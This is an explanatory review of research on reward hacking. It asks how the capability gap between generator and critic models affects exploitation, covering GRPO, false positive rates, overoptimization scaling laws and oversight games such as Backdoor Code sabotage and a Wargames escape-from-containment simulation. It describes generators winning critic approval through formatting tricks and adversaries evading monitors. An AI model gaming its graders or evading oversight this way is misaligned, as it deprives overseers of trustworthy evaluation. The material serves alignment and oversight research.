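# How the capability gap between generator and critic models affects exploitation of the critic

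## Generators, critics and what exploitation means

AI developers increasingly use one language model to train and check another. The *generator* produces answers, code or research, and the *critic* scores them or decides which to accept. Papers often call the generator the policy, and the critic a judge, verifier, grader or reward model. A critic is cheap and works on tasks for which nobody has written an automatic test, but it makes mistakes. A generator trained against a critic can learn to win approval with outputs that are no better, or are worse, by a more reliable standard. This is *exploitation*, or reward hacking. Because the critic is often the smaller or older model, it matters whether exploitation grows with the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between the two models.

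*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a clear, accidental case of exploitation. Su was training four open models on four mixes of tasks, 16 runs in all. In one run the generator was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and its only reward came from GPT-4o, which compared each answer with the answer key. Little changed for about 400 training steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions outside the training data, rose from about 5% to about 95%.

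The model had not learned any facts. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers correct at the end of training, up from 5.3% before training, but the share containing the reference answer was 6.7%, compared with 8.0% before. (Su does not explain why this sample scored so far below the training curve.) The model had learned a layout with headers, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context:". Su ran the grading five times and got nearly the same result each time, so chance in the grading was not the cause. Su also had GPT-4o restyle the untrained model's answers with headers and bullets without changing the content, and their score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The restyling might have altered some facts, but the result suggests that layout alone raises the score.

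GPT-4o, the critic, was surely more capable than the generator and had the answer key, so a generator can exploit a critic stronger than itself. But a flawed critic isn't always exploited. The other 15 runs looked normal, including one that trained the larger Qwen3-8B on the same questions.

### How training finds the critic's mistakes

Su's runs used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that many of the experiments on this subject share. One training step goes like this:

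1. The generator writes several answers to the same question, commonly eight.
2. The critic scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which is positive for answers that scored above average.
4. The algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less probable.

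Training repeats this step hundreds of times. The critic's score is the only signal of correctness, so a wrong answer that the critic accepts is reinforced exactly as much as a right one. An accepted answer is reinforced more strongly when fewer answers in its group are accepted. If the critic accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.5; if it accepts five, each gets about 0.7. A false positive therefore has a large effect on hard questions, where the generator seldom gets an answer accepted by being right.

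A critic has many flaws, and training does not find them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether the first trick to take over is the one with the highest *exposure*, defined as how often the generator produces a trick multiplied by how often the critic accepts it. The 14 kinds of trick included a lone "{" and the bare words "Thought process:" in place of a solution. Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs, all 12 on hard questions. The trick with the highest exposure took over first in all 12, while the trick that the critic accepted most readily came first in only 6. In a further test with two tricks, the critic accepted one 61% of the time and the other 90%. Training found the 61% trick first because the generator produced it several times as often.

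A trick must also meet another condition to become more common: the critic has to accept it more often than it accepts the other answers in the group. In one run, a trick with a 30% acceptance rate did not become more common because the critic was already accepting 26% of all answers.

Before these runs, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the generator, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce the 14 tricks, because one of them appeared in only 19 of its 174,760 ordinary answers. Their result is good evidence about which mistakes training amplifies, but much weaker evidence about how often a generator finds such mistakes on its own.

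### Error rates before and after adaptation

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a critic accepts. It depends on the outputs as well as the critic, so a rate measured once on a fixed set may no longer hold after training changes what the generator produces.

Suppose a generator answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, and the critic accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The critic approves 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones, 48 in all. The generator then trains until its wrong answers are so plausible that the critic accepts 80% of them, while its accuracy stays the same. Approvals rise to 84, of which 48 are for wrong answers. The critic would also have approved about 84 answers if its error rates had stayed the same and the generator had improved to about 91 right answers. The approval rate alone therefore cannot show whether the generator became more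 accurate or better at misleading the critic.

Checking whether the critic's approval was deserved requires a *reference standard*, which can be an answer key, a stronger model or a panel. Papers often call it "gold". It has to stay out of the training, and it has errors of its own. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used a program that extracts the final number from a maths solution. In a check of 300 answers that the critic had accepted and the program had marked wrong, the program had misread 5.7%.

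The arithmetic above is close to what happens in practice. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer grade-school maths questions, judge their own answers without a key, and train to prefer the answers they had accepted. The 4-billion-parameter model's approval rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while its true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. To see what had changed, Zhou used the original model as a *frozen critic*, one that receives no updates, to judge wrong answers from before and after training. Its false positive rate was 0.65 on the earlier answers and 0.89 on the later ones. The rate rose from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14-billion model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion model, which was the strictest critic of the three on the earlier answers and the most lenient on the later ones.

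The samples are small (128 questions), and Zhou deliberately suppressed the models' written reasoning to keep their accuracy low. The cause still seems well established, because the inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key and kept everything else the same.

A critic's starting error rate has some value, but it can't substitute for the final rate. In two of Wang's settings, which used the same generator with different critics, one critic's false positive rate rose from 0.161 to 0.47 and the other's from 0.449 to 0.99. The critic that started with the lower rate in this comparison also ended with the lower rate.

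A critic's errors matter much more when the generator can adapt to them than when they are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and sometimes inverted all the test results for a group of answers. With 20% of groups inverted, the final score was still within about a percentage point of the score from training on clean results, although the uncertainty allows a loss of nearly three points. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability p, the average training signal is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 20%, the signal is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction, which explains why training tolerates the errors.

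A generator can't learn to exploit random mistakes, because a bad program that passes once fails the next time. It can learn to exploit a critic that consistently favors confident prose or bullet points. When Plesner and colleagues replaced real tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted their results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704. That comparison comes from one run and does not isolate the cause, but it is consistent with the generator exploiting systematic mistakes.

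### Measuring the critic and the pressure on it

A critic can achieve a false positive rate of zero by rejecting everything, so researchers also use the *AUC*, which is the probability that the critic scores a random correct output above a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for accepting an output, but it can change with the generator. One of Wang's critics had an AUC of 0.740 on the answers of a generator with half a billion parameters and 0.677 on those of a generator three times that size.

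Experiments must also record how strongly the generator has been optimized against the critic. The number of training steps is an imprecise measure because steps vary in size. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far training has moved the generator. To calculate it, researchers sample answers from the trained generator, divide each answer's probability by its probability before training, and average the logarithms of these ratios. An unchanged generator has a KL divergence of zero. At 5 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, a typical answer is roughly 150 times as probable as it was before training.

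A developer can also optimize against a critic without training any model. In *best-of-n* selection, the generator writes n answers and the developer keeps the one the critic scores highest. As n grows, the chosen answer is more likely to be one the critic has overrated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of this procedure as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is an upper bound and not always exact.

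Steps, KL divergence and n all measure *optimization pressure*, but they are not interchangeable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach a comparable result, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare methods.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of the capability gap is the ratio of the two models' parameter counts. The gap can also be measured by task accuracy, the share of problems each model solves by itself, or by ratings based on comparisons between models. In the Elo system, borrowed from chess, a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) use Chatbot Arena ratings as a proxy for general ability, but warn that these may partly reflect what people like.

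These measures can give quite different results for the same pair. One of Wang's critics had only 0.39 times as many parameters as the generator but solved nearly as many of the test problems, 58.5% against 61%. Critics with similar size ratios can also differ in how well they judge. Two critics from different model families were 16.4 and 15.5 times the size of the same generator, and the slightly smaller one was the better judge, with an AUC of 0.885 against 0.842.

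The gap also changes during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) paired a generator in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Flash Lite as critic. Despite its size, the critic was slightly more accurate at first, solving about 66% of the problems, and the generator overtook it only after some training. A claim that exploitation gets worse "when the critic is weaker" is therefore unclear unless it specifies how weakness is measured and at what point in training.

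### Three explanations

The experiments on this subject test three explanations for how soon exploitation begins (its *onset*) and how far it goes before leveling off (its *plateau*).

According to the gap explanation, exploitation depends on how much more capable the generator is than the critic. A more capable generator can make errors the critic cannot catch. Kenton and colleagues take this view, writing that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model being trained.

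Under the critic explanation, exploitation depends mainly on how well the critic distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the generator's ability has little effect. If a critic accepts fluent solutions with an arithmetic error in the last step, even a small generator will produce some.

The pressure explanation holds that any fixed, imperfect critic fails under enough optimization. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that strong optimization drives a generator towards outputs that were rare in the critic's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the typical pattern, in which true quality at first grows like the square root of the KL divergence, then declines past some threshold.

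The explanations come apart when only one of the two models grows:

| What sets exploitation | Only the generator grows | Only the critic grows |
|---|---|---|
| The capability gap | Earlier onset, higher plateau | Later onset, lower plateau |
| The critic's own quality | Little change | Later onset, lower plateau, if the larger critic judges better |
| Optimization pressure | Little change at equal pressure | Little change at equal pressure |

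The gap explanation and the critic explanation both predict that a larger critic will resist exploitation better, so this result doesn't favor one over the other. Using a larger generator, or comparing pairs with similar gaps but different critics, would better distinguish the two explanations.

The difference between the critic's approval rate and the generator's true accuracy can understate exploitation when the generator is accurate. As Zhou points out, this difference can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, and a larger generator usually makes fewer errors. With its written reasoning restored, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 84% of a related set of problems, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 0.09, compared with 0.74 in the setting where its reasoning was suppressed. But the critic's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it approved, was still 0.54, so anyone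 who measured exploitation by the difference alone could mistake a more accurate generator for a more honest one.

The explanations can also be true together. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the threshold at which quality begins to fall depends on how much comparison data was used to train the critic, so the critic's quality matters even in a theory based on pressure. An experiment can refute only the strong version of the pressure explanation, which holds that the choice of critic makes no difference at equal pressure.

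## What a gap does when nothing is trained against the critic

One way to isolate the effect of the capability gap is to leave out training. If the generator isn't trained to win the critic's approval, optimization pressure is close to zero, and any remaining harm must come from the gap or from the critic's own quality. Engels and colleagues measured this with games between an overseer (the critic) and an adversary (the generator) prompted to get past the overseer. Fourteen models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to the early-2025 version of GPT-4o, played both roles against one another, and each game ended in a win for one side.

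### From general ability to skill at one game

Engels and colleagues summarize the results as Elo ratings. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the adversary's is E_H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its adversary has a predicted win rate of 50%. That rate falls to 24% if the overseer is rated 200 points lower, and to 9.1% if it is rated 400 points lower. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Each model gets two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as adversary, fitted to match the observed win rates as closely as possible.

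These game ratings are separate from a model's general rating, which comes from Chatbot Arena. Engels and colleagues relate the two with a line that has a plateau at each end. The game rating is flat below some level of general ability, where a model can't play properly, for instance because it makes illegal moves. Above that level the rating rises in a straight line, then flattens again once the model plays as well as the game allows. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, whatever their general ability.

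They tested this shape on a counting game in which players take turns counting up by one to four numbers and whoever says "21" wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the results showed both plateaus with a rise between them. Because an oversight game may not show all three parts, they used a statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters to choose, for each game, between a plain line and a line with one or two plateaus.

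The slope of the line is the number of game points a model gains for each point of general rating, and it determines how much a gap in general rating affects the overseer's chance of winning. If the two models start with equal game ratings and the adversary then gains 400 general points, the overseer's chance stays at 50% when the adversary's slope is zero. It falls to 24% at a slope of 0.5, 9.1% at a slope of 1, and 1% at a slope of 2.

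The overseer's slope doesn't affect that calculation. It matters when a developer swaps in a weaker overseer, because losing 400 general points then sets the overseer back by 400 times its slope. The same 400-point gap can therefore do almost no harm to oversight or ruin it, depending on which model's ability changed. The pure gap explanation, in which only the difference in ability matters, is correct in this model only if the two slopes are equal. If the adversary's slope is near zero, the critic explanation fits better.

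### Four games and a 400-point gap

In *Mafia*, a party game, five villagers act as overseers and one hidden Mafia member is the adversary. The adversary eliminates a villager each night, and the survivors discuss and vote out a suspect each day. The game tests whether models can identify a hidden opponent from conversation. Models improved at both roles roughly in line with their general ability. Engels and colleagues tested only this configuration and warn that a different number of players could change the slopes.

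In *Debate*, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer is a judge who picks the winner without seeing the source text. The questions came from four datasets, 20 from each. The game measures whether the judge picks the right answer. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were hardly any better at persuading the judge.

*Backdoor Code* measures how well an overseer detects sabotage. The adversary alters a correct Python program so that it fails on one particular input but still passes the ordinary tests. The overseer then reads the program and decides, by a majority of five judgements, whether someone has tampered with it. The adversary loses if the overseer detects the change or if none of its five attempts produces a working alteration. More capable adversaries produced more working alterations, but their working alterations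 were no more likely to escape detection. The adversary's steep slope in this game therefore seems to reflect programming ability rather than skill at misleading a critic.

*Wargames* is a simulation of an AI company. The adversary plays an AI system that wants to escape containment, and the overseer plays the system that monitors it. Both submit five actions for each simulated month. According to Engels and colleagues' summary of the work, a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides who has won. So the game measures how well the narrator thinks a written plan would work, and the narrator is also one of the 14 models in the study.

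Engels and colleagues then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the adversary's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's:

| Game | Role with the steeper slope | Success rate at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

These win rates are predicted from the fitted lines, not observed. The most and least capable models in the study were 274 points apart, so no pair played at a gap of 400. The calculation also assumes that no plateau affects the result and that the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps, a procedure explained below.

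Even with that help, the results in three of the four games are within five points of the 9.1% that the plain Elo formula gives a player rated 400 points lower. A steeper slope for the overseer, which Mafia and Wargames both have, therefore gave little protection at a 400-point gap. A result near 9.1% doesn't show that a game's slopes are close to 1, because in Backdoor Code a low starting point and a steep slope for the adversary happen to combine into a similar number.

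Debate has the highest success rate of the four games, but its judge does only 1.7 percentage points better than a coin flip, which is right half the time. In the other three games, a random player almost never wins. The 9.1% figure is also a poor comparison for debate, because a judge who was right only 9.1% of the time on two-sided questions would be very informative. Reversing every verdict would give the right answer 90.9% of the time.

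In debate, the debaters' fitted slope is close to zero, so a wider gap barely lowers the judge's success rate. This is probably because one of the two debaters defends the correct answer, so a more capable model strengthens the case for the right answer as well as the wrong one. The overseer has no such help in the other three games.

The slopes also imply that if developers upgrade both models and keep the gap between them constant, oversight should improve in Mafia, Debate and Wargames and get worse in Backdoor Code. Given how the adversary's points arise in Backdoor Code, the predicted decline there may reflect models learning to program more than the future of code review.

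### Oversight in several steps

A developer who trusts a weak model and wants to use a much stronger one could work up to it in stages. The trusted model checks a somewhat stronger model. If the check succeeds, that model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Each check is easier than having the weak model check the target directly, because the gap is smaller. But every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

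The calculation is simplest when both slopes are 1 and the steps are of equal size. Let D be the general gap between the first overseer and the target, and let A be the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning the number of game points by which an overseer outrates an adversary of the same general ability. With n steps, the adversary's lead at each step is D/n − A, and the chance that all n checks succeed is

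P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

Engels and colleagues write this with different symbols. The best n has no closed formula, so one computes P(1), P(2), P(3) and so on until the result begins to fall. For a gap of 400 the formula gives:

| Overseer's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 200 points | 24.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% | 16.8% |
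| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% |

If the adversary has an advantage of 400 points, its lead in a single step is 400 − 400 = 0, so the overseer wins 50% of the time. With two steps, the lead is 200 − 400 = −200, so the overseer wins each check 76% of the time and both checks 57.7% of the time. A third step raises the chance per check to 82%, but the overseer wins all three only 55.7% of the time, so two steps are best.

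If the overseer has no advantage, every extra step lowers the chance of success. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is optimal in that case, and also when the game is extremely hard for the overseer. Intermediate models can amplify an advantage the overseer already has, especially at larger gaps, but they can't create one. At a gap of 800 and an advantage of 400, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time and four steps succeed 33.3% of the time. In games that are very easy for the overseer, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the gap. That is about 2.3 steps for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

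When the slopes are unequal, the best number of steps depends on which is steeper. If the overseer's slope is steeper, its advantage grows with each step up the chain, so more steps are best for wider gaps. For Backdoor Code, where the adversary's slope is steeper, two steps are best in a middle range of gaps and one step is best for wider gaps.

The formula assumes that a model which loses to its overseer can then be trusted as the next overseer. This assumption seems the most likely to fail. In the games, the overseer wins by spotting a saboteur or picking the right side of a debate, but the next step needs a model that will itself oversee honestly. Catching a model at sabotage doesn't make it honest, and none of the four games includes the retraining it would need before becoming an overseer.

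Multiplying the chances also assumes that the checks are independent. Engels and colleagues simulated only single checks, and they note that real ones may depend on each other in ways that compound or reduce errors. If the second model in a chain passes its check with a hidden flaw, it then oversees the third, and the formula no longer describes that third check. A developer also needs trusted models at suitable intervals, and lines fitted over a range of 274 points have to stay straight over a much wider range. Finally, the success rate applies to one use of the procedure. A chain that works 90% of the time has a less than even chance of working seven times in a row, which matters for anyone using it to oversee a long series of research projects.

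### Ordinary mistakes by more capable models

Most critics grade models that have simply attempted the task, not models told to deceive them, and a capability gap could be harmless there. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 models, each serving as both generator and critic. The models answered 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. For each problem, the critics judged eight answers from every generator, four right and four wrong where possible, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

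As the generators became more capable, the critics caught a substantially smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted a slightly larger share of the right ones. The false positive rate rose even though no generator had ever trained against a critic. Problem difficulty is probably not the cause. A capable model's mistakes come mostly from hard problems, but the share of wrong answers that critics caught showed no consistent relation to difficulty.

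This supports at least the part of the gap explanation that says a better generator makes errors that are harder to catch. It fits poorly with Backdoor Code, where a working alteration was no harder to detect when its author was more capable. Perhaps deliberate sabotage leaves the same kind of trace however capable the author is, while a capable model's honest mistakes are harder to catch because the reasoning around them is mostly sound.

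Using a stronger critic only partly solves the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, critics that solved more problems were also better at judging answers. On easy problems, problem-solving ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only past a threshold. Zhou and colleagues also found cases, including those with strong generators, in which GPT-4o was no more useful as a filter than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, because neither helped much.

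### How long a trained judge stays useful

A critic often has to judge models newer than itself. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this by sorting generators into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. The weak generators solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the strong ones solved 42% to 50%.

The judges saw two answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. Both answers came from the same generator, so a judge could not succeed by recognizing a more reliable model's style. Singh and colleagues counted a judgement as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both possible orders, so random guessing scores 25%. They used the same questions for the weak and the strong test sets, so a difference between the two can't come from harder questions.

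They trained three judges, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, on explanations and verdicts written by GPT-4o. One recipe had the judge imitate explanations that reached the right verdict, another taught it to prefer those to explanations that reached the wrong one, and a third combined the two. The combined recipe generally gave the most accurate judges. Its results on maths questions that the judges had not seen in training were:

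| Judge | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Judges trained on weak generators' answers were less accurate when judging strong generators' answers, in all nine combinations of judge and recipe. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, with an average of 3.6. Singh and colleagues also tested two of the judges on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, where accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 1.8 points.

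Most of the loss seems to come from the answers themselves rather than from outdated training data, because the same judges were already 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the strong generators' maths answers before any training. This fits the finding that capable models make less obvious mistakes.

The loss is not permanent, though. Training the same judges on strong generators' answers raised their accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and eight of the nine judges then did better on strong answers than on weak ones. The judges and generators stayed the same size, so a difference in general ability can't fully explain the loss. Accuracy depended on whether the judge had learned to assess that kind of answer, which supports the critic explanation.

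Comparing judges of different sizes also gives no sign that the loss grows with the gap, though three judges are too few to establish a trend. The 24-billion-parameter judge solved 42% of the maths problems by itself, not far below the best of the strong generators, while Ministral 8B solved 26%. The larger judge was clearly more accurate and its gap to the strong generators was much narrower, but its average loss was slightly larger (3.4 points against 3.0).

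A developer might prefer to update an old judge instead of training a new one. When Singh and colleagues gave the judges trained on weak answers one more round of training on strong answers, the drop in accuracy from weak to strong answers shrank to between 0.4 and 2.9 points. But on strong answers, the updated judges were still about 4 points less accurate than judges trained on such answers from the start. Ministral 8B did not improve on strong answers at all, and its drop shrank only because it had become worse at judging weak ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the benefit of training from scratch largely disappears for two of the three judges.

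New questions lowered the judges' scores more than new generators did. Judges trained on weak answers scored 2.1 to 8.0 points lower on unfamiliar maths problems than on new answers to problems from their training. An old critic used on a new model will usually have to judge answers that come from a new generator and address new questions.

None of these experiments trained a generator against the critic. The adversaries in the games were only prompted, and the generators in the judge study had never received a score from the judges. The false positive rates of Wang's two critics more than doubled while generators trained against them, a much larger change than the few points of pairwise accuracy the judges here lost when the generator was stronger, though the two measures are not directly comparable. A gap that barely lowers a static judge's accuracy might still affect how soon a generator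 finds the judge's weaknesses during training. Testing this requires generators of several sizes, each trained against critics of several sizes.

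## Early measurements with reward models of different sizes

In an early experiment of this kind, from 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI varied the critic's size by a factor of 1,000 and, in a smaller test, compared two sizes of generator. Their critics were *reward models*, language models that score an answer numerically without writing out a verdict.

### A large critic in place of people

Developers usually train a reward model on human choices between pairs of answers. To measure how far a generator then exploits it, they would need many more human judgements, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people:

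1. A generator wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions.
2. The 6-billion model marked the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers kept back for testing.
3. Smaller critics, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these preferences.
4. The researchers optimized a generator against one of the smaller critics, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and used the 6-billion model only to measure the results.

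The large model is the reference standard in this experiment, so any disagreement with it counts as the small critic's error. The experiment therefore does not account for differences between the large model's preferences and those of people.

A critic with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, it scored "A sponge" highest, and the large model also scored that answer well. Out of 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high as the sponge, while the large model gave the tornado a negative score. Out of 30,000, it chose a pothole, which the large model rated slightly above the sponge. The large model, which serves as the reference standard, therefore gives some odd scores too. Results for a single question are also erratic, and the curves below are smooth only because they average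 over many questions.

### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized generator and the original one. Let R be the average score from the large model, set to zero for the original generator. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit their measurements:

- for best-of-n selection, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d)

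The constants α and β depend on the critic. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces it.

Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. At that point the bracketed term in the formula, α − β log d, equals β, so the peak's height is βd.

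| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/4β | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score for best-of-n, but that is where the maximum lies, not how high it is.)

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true score under best-of-n selection peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The true score falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, although the critic's score for the chosen answer can only go up as n grows.

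If a better critic lowers β by a fifth, to 0.20, the peak moves to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers, and its height rises to 1.25. The developer can then search nearly ten times as many answers before quality starts to fall, but the maximum gain in quality is only a quarter larger.

In reinforcement learning, the KL divergence at which the score peaks depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. Lowering β by a fifth, to 0.4, moves the peak to about 20 nats and raises it to 1.79.

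Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying out shapes on their data, so a good fit to that data is weak evidence for them. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). No similar advance prediction supports the reinforcement-learning formula, which probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

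### What a larger critic changes

As the critic grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. In best-of-n selection, α also changed smoothly. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the critic's size, so a larger critic helped almost entirely by lowering β, which made the peak later and higher.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants as traces of two kinds of error. The first is plain noise. Suppose a critic's score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. Picking high-scoring answers then partly means picking lucky errors. For each extra point of critic score, the expected true quality rises by only

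Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

which is half a point if the two variances are equal. This kind of error wastes optimization, but it can't make true quality fall, because the fraction is always positive.

A fall requires the second kind of error, which occurs on answers unlike those in the critic's training data. In the paper's example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the critic may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The paper attributes β mostly to this second kind of error, which would mean that a larger critic stays reliable further from its training data. This interpretation is plausible, but no experiment in the paper separates the two kinds of error.

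Since the gap explanation and the critic explanation both predict this benefit, the test with a larger generator is more informative.

### A larger generator against the same critic

Gao and colleagues compared a generator with 6 billion parameters to their usual one with 1.2 billion, optimizing both against the critic with 12 million parameters. The larger generator started with better answers and improved less. True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both generators, although the researchers had expected the larger one to over-optimize much faster. The difference between the critic's score and the large model's score, which measures how far each generator exploited the critic, was also almost the same.

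Repeating the comparison with a critic of 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The generators were 100 and 500 times the size of the critic in the first comparison, and 0.4 and 2 times its size in the second. Making the generator five times larger therefore made little difference, even when it went from being smaller than the critic to being larger, but the critic's size mattered a great deal. This pattern is expected if exploitation depends on the critic itself, and hard to explain if it depends on the capability gap.

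After the same number of training steps, the 6-billion-parameter generator had moved less far in KL divergence than the smaller one. Comparing the generators at equal KL divergence therefore did not hide faster movement by the larger one. Gao and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mostly reweights answers the generator could already give. A larger generator would then start from a better imitation of human answers without optimizing any harder against the critic.

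Still, the evidence covers only two generator sizes, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed a trend. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a critic deliberately, and warn that the curves may no longer hold once models can. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews research on size and over-optimization, still labels this finding "two sizes". Later work with more sizes is less reassuring. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter generator trained against a critic that reasons before scoring peaked near step 130, and a 4-billion-parameter one near step 320.

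In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a generator directly on comparisons, without a separate critic. A 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized almost at once, while a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized least. In these methods one network is in effect both generator and critic, so both grow together and the result doesn't isolate the effect of generator size.

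### More capable agents and hand-written rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about generators. They studied agents in several reinforcement-learning environments, each trained on a reward that only approximated the true goal. They varied the agents' capability by changing model size, how finely the agents could control their actions, the noise in their observations, and training time.

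More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, agents past a certain level of capability behaved in a qualitatively different way, and the true reward dropped sharply. These jumps are a problem for monitoring because the behavior of an agent just below the threshold is little help in predicting what a slightly more capable one will do.

The two findings are compatible, because the experiments differ in what plays the critic and in what counts as capability.

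A flaw in a hand-written reward can go unexploited until the agent is skilled enough to reach it. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every piece of litter it picks up. A clumsy robot can earn points only by cleaning, but a more dexterous one can tip out the bin and collect the same litter again, after which its score no longer measures how clean the room is. A learned reward model, however, has many kinds of errors, and some of them reward things that any language model can produce, such as longer answers. If even the 1.2-billion-parameter generator could reach most of the 12-million-parameter critic's errors, a larger generator had little left to discover.

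The agent experiments also use a broader definition of capability, which includes longer training and finer control. Longer training adds optimization pressure, and finer control lets an agent do things that were previously impossible. Gao and colleagues changed only the number of parameters and compared the generators at equal KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* adds that parameter count is an ambiguous measure of capability, because training a larger model most efficiently also requires proportionally more text.

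With only two generator sizes, the 2022 language-model experiments also could not have revealed a threshold. Their data are consistent with a jump in exploitation somewhere above 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss models that learn to manipulate their critics. The agent results are probably a better guide than the language-model results for critics whose flaws take skill to exploit.

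### Critic data and critic size

Gao and colleagues tried to improve reward models by making them larger and by training them on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave the same final score as training once, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

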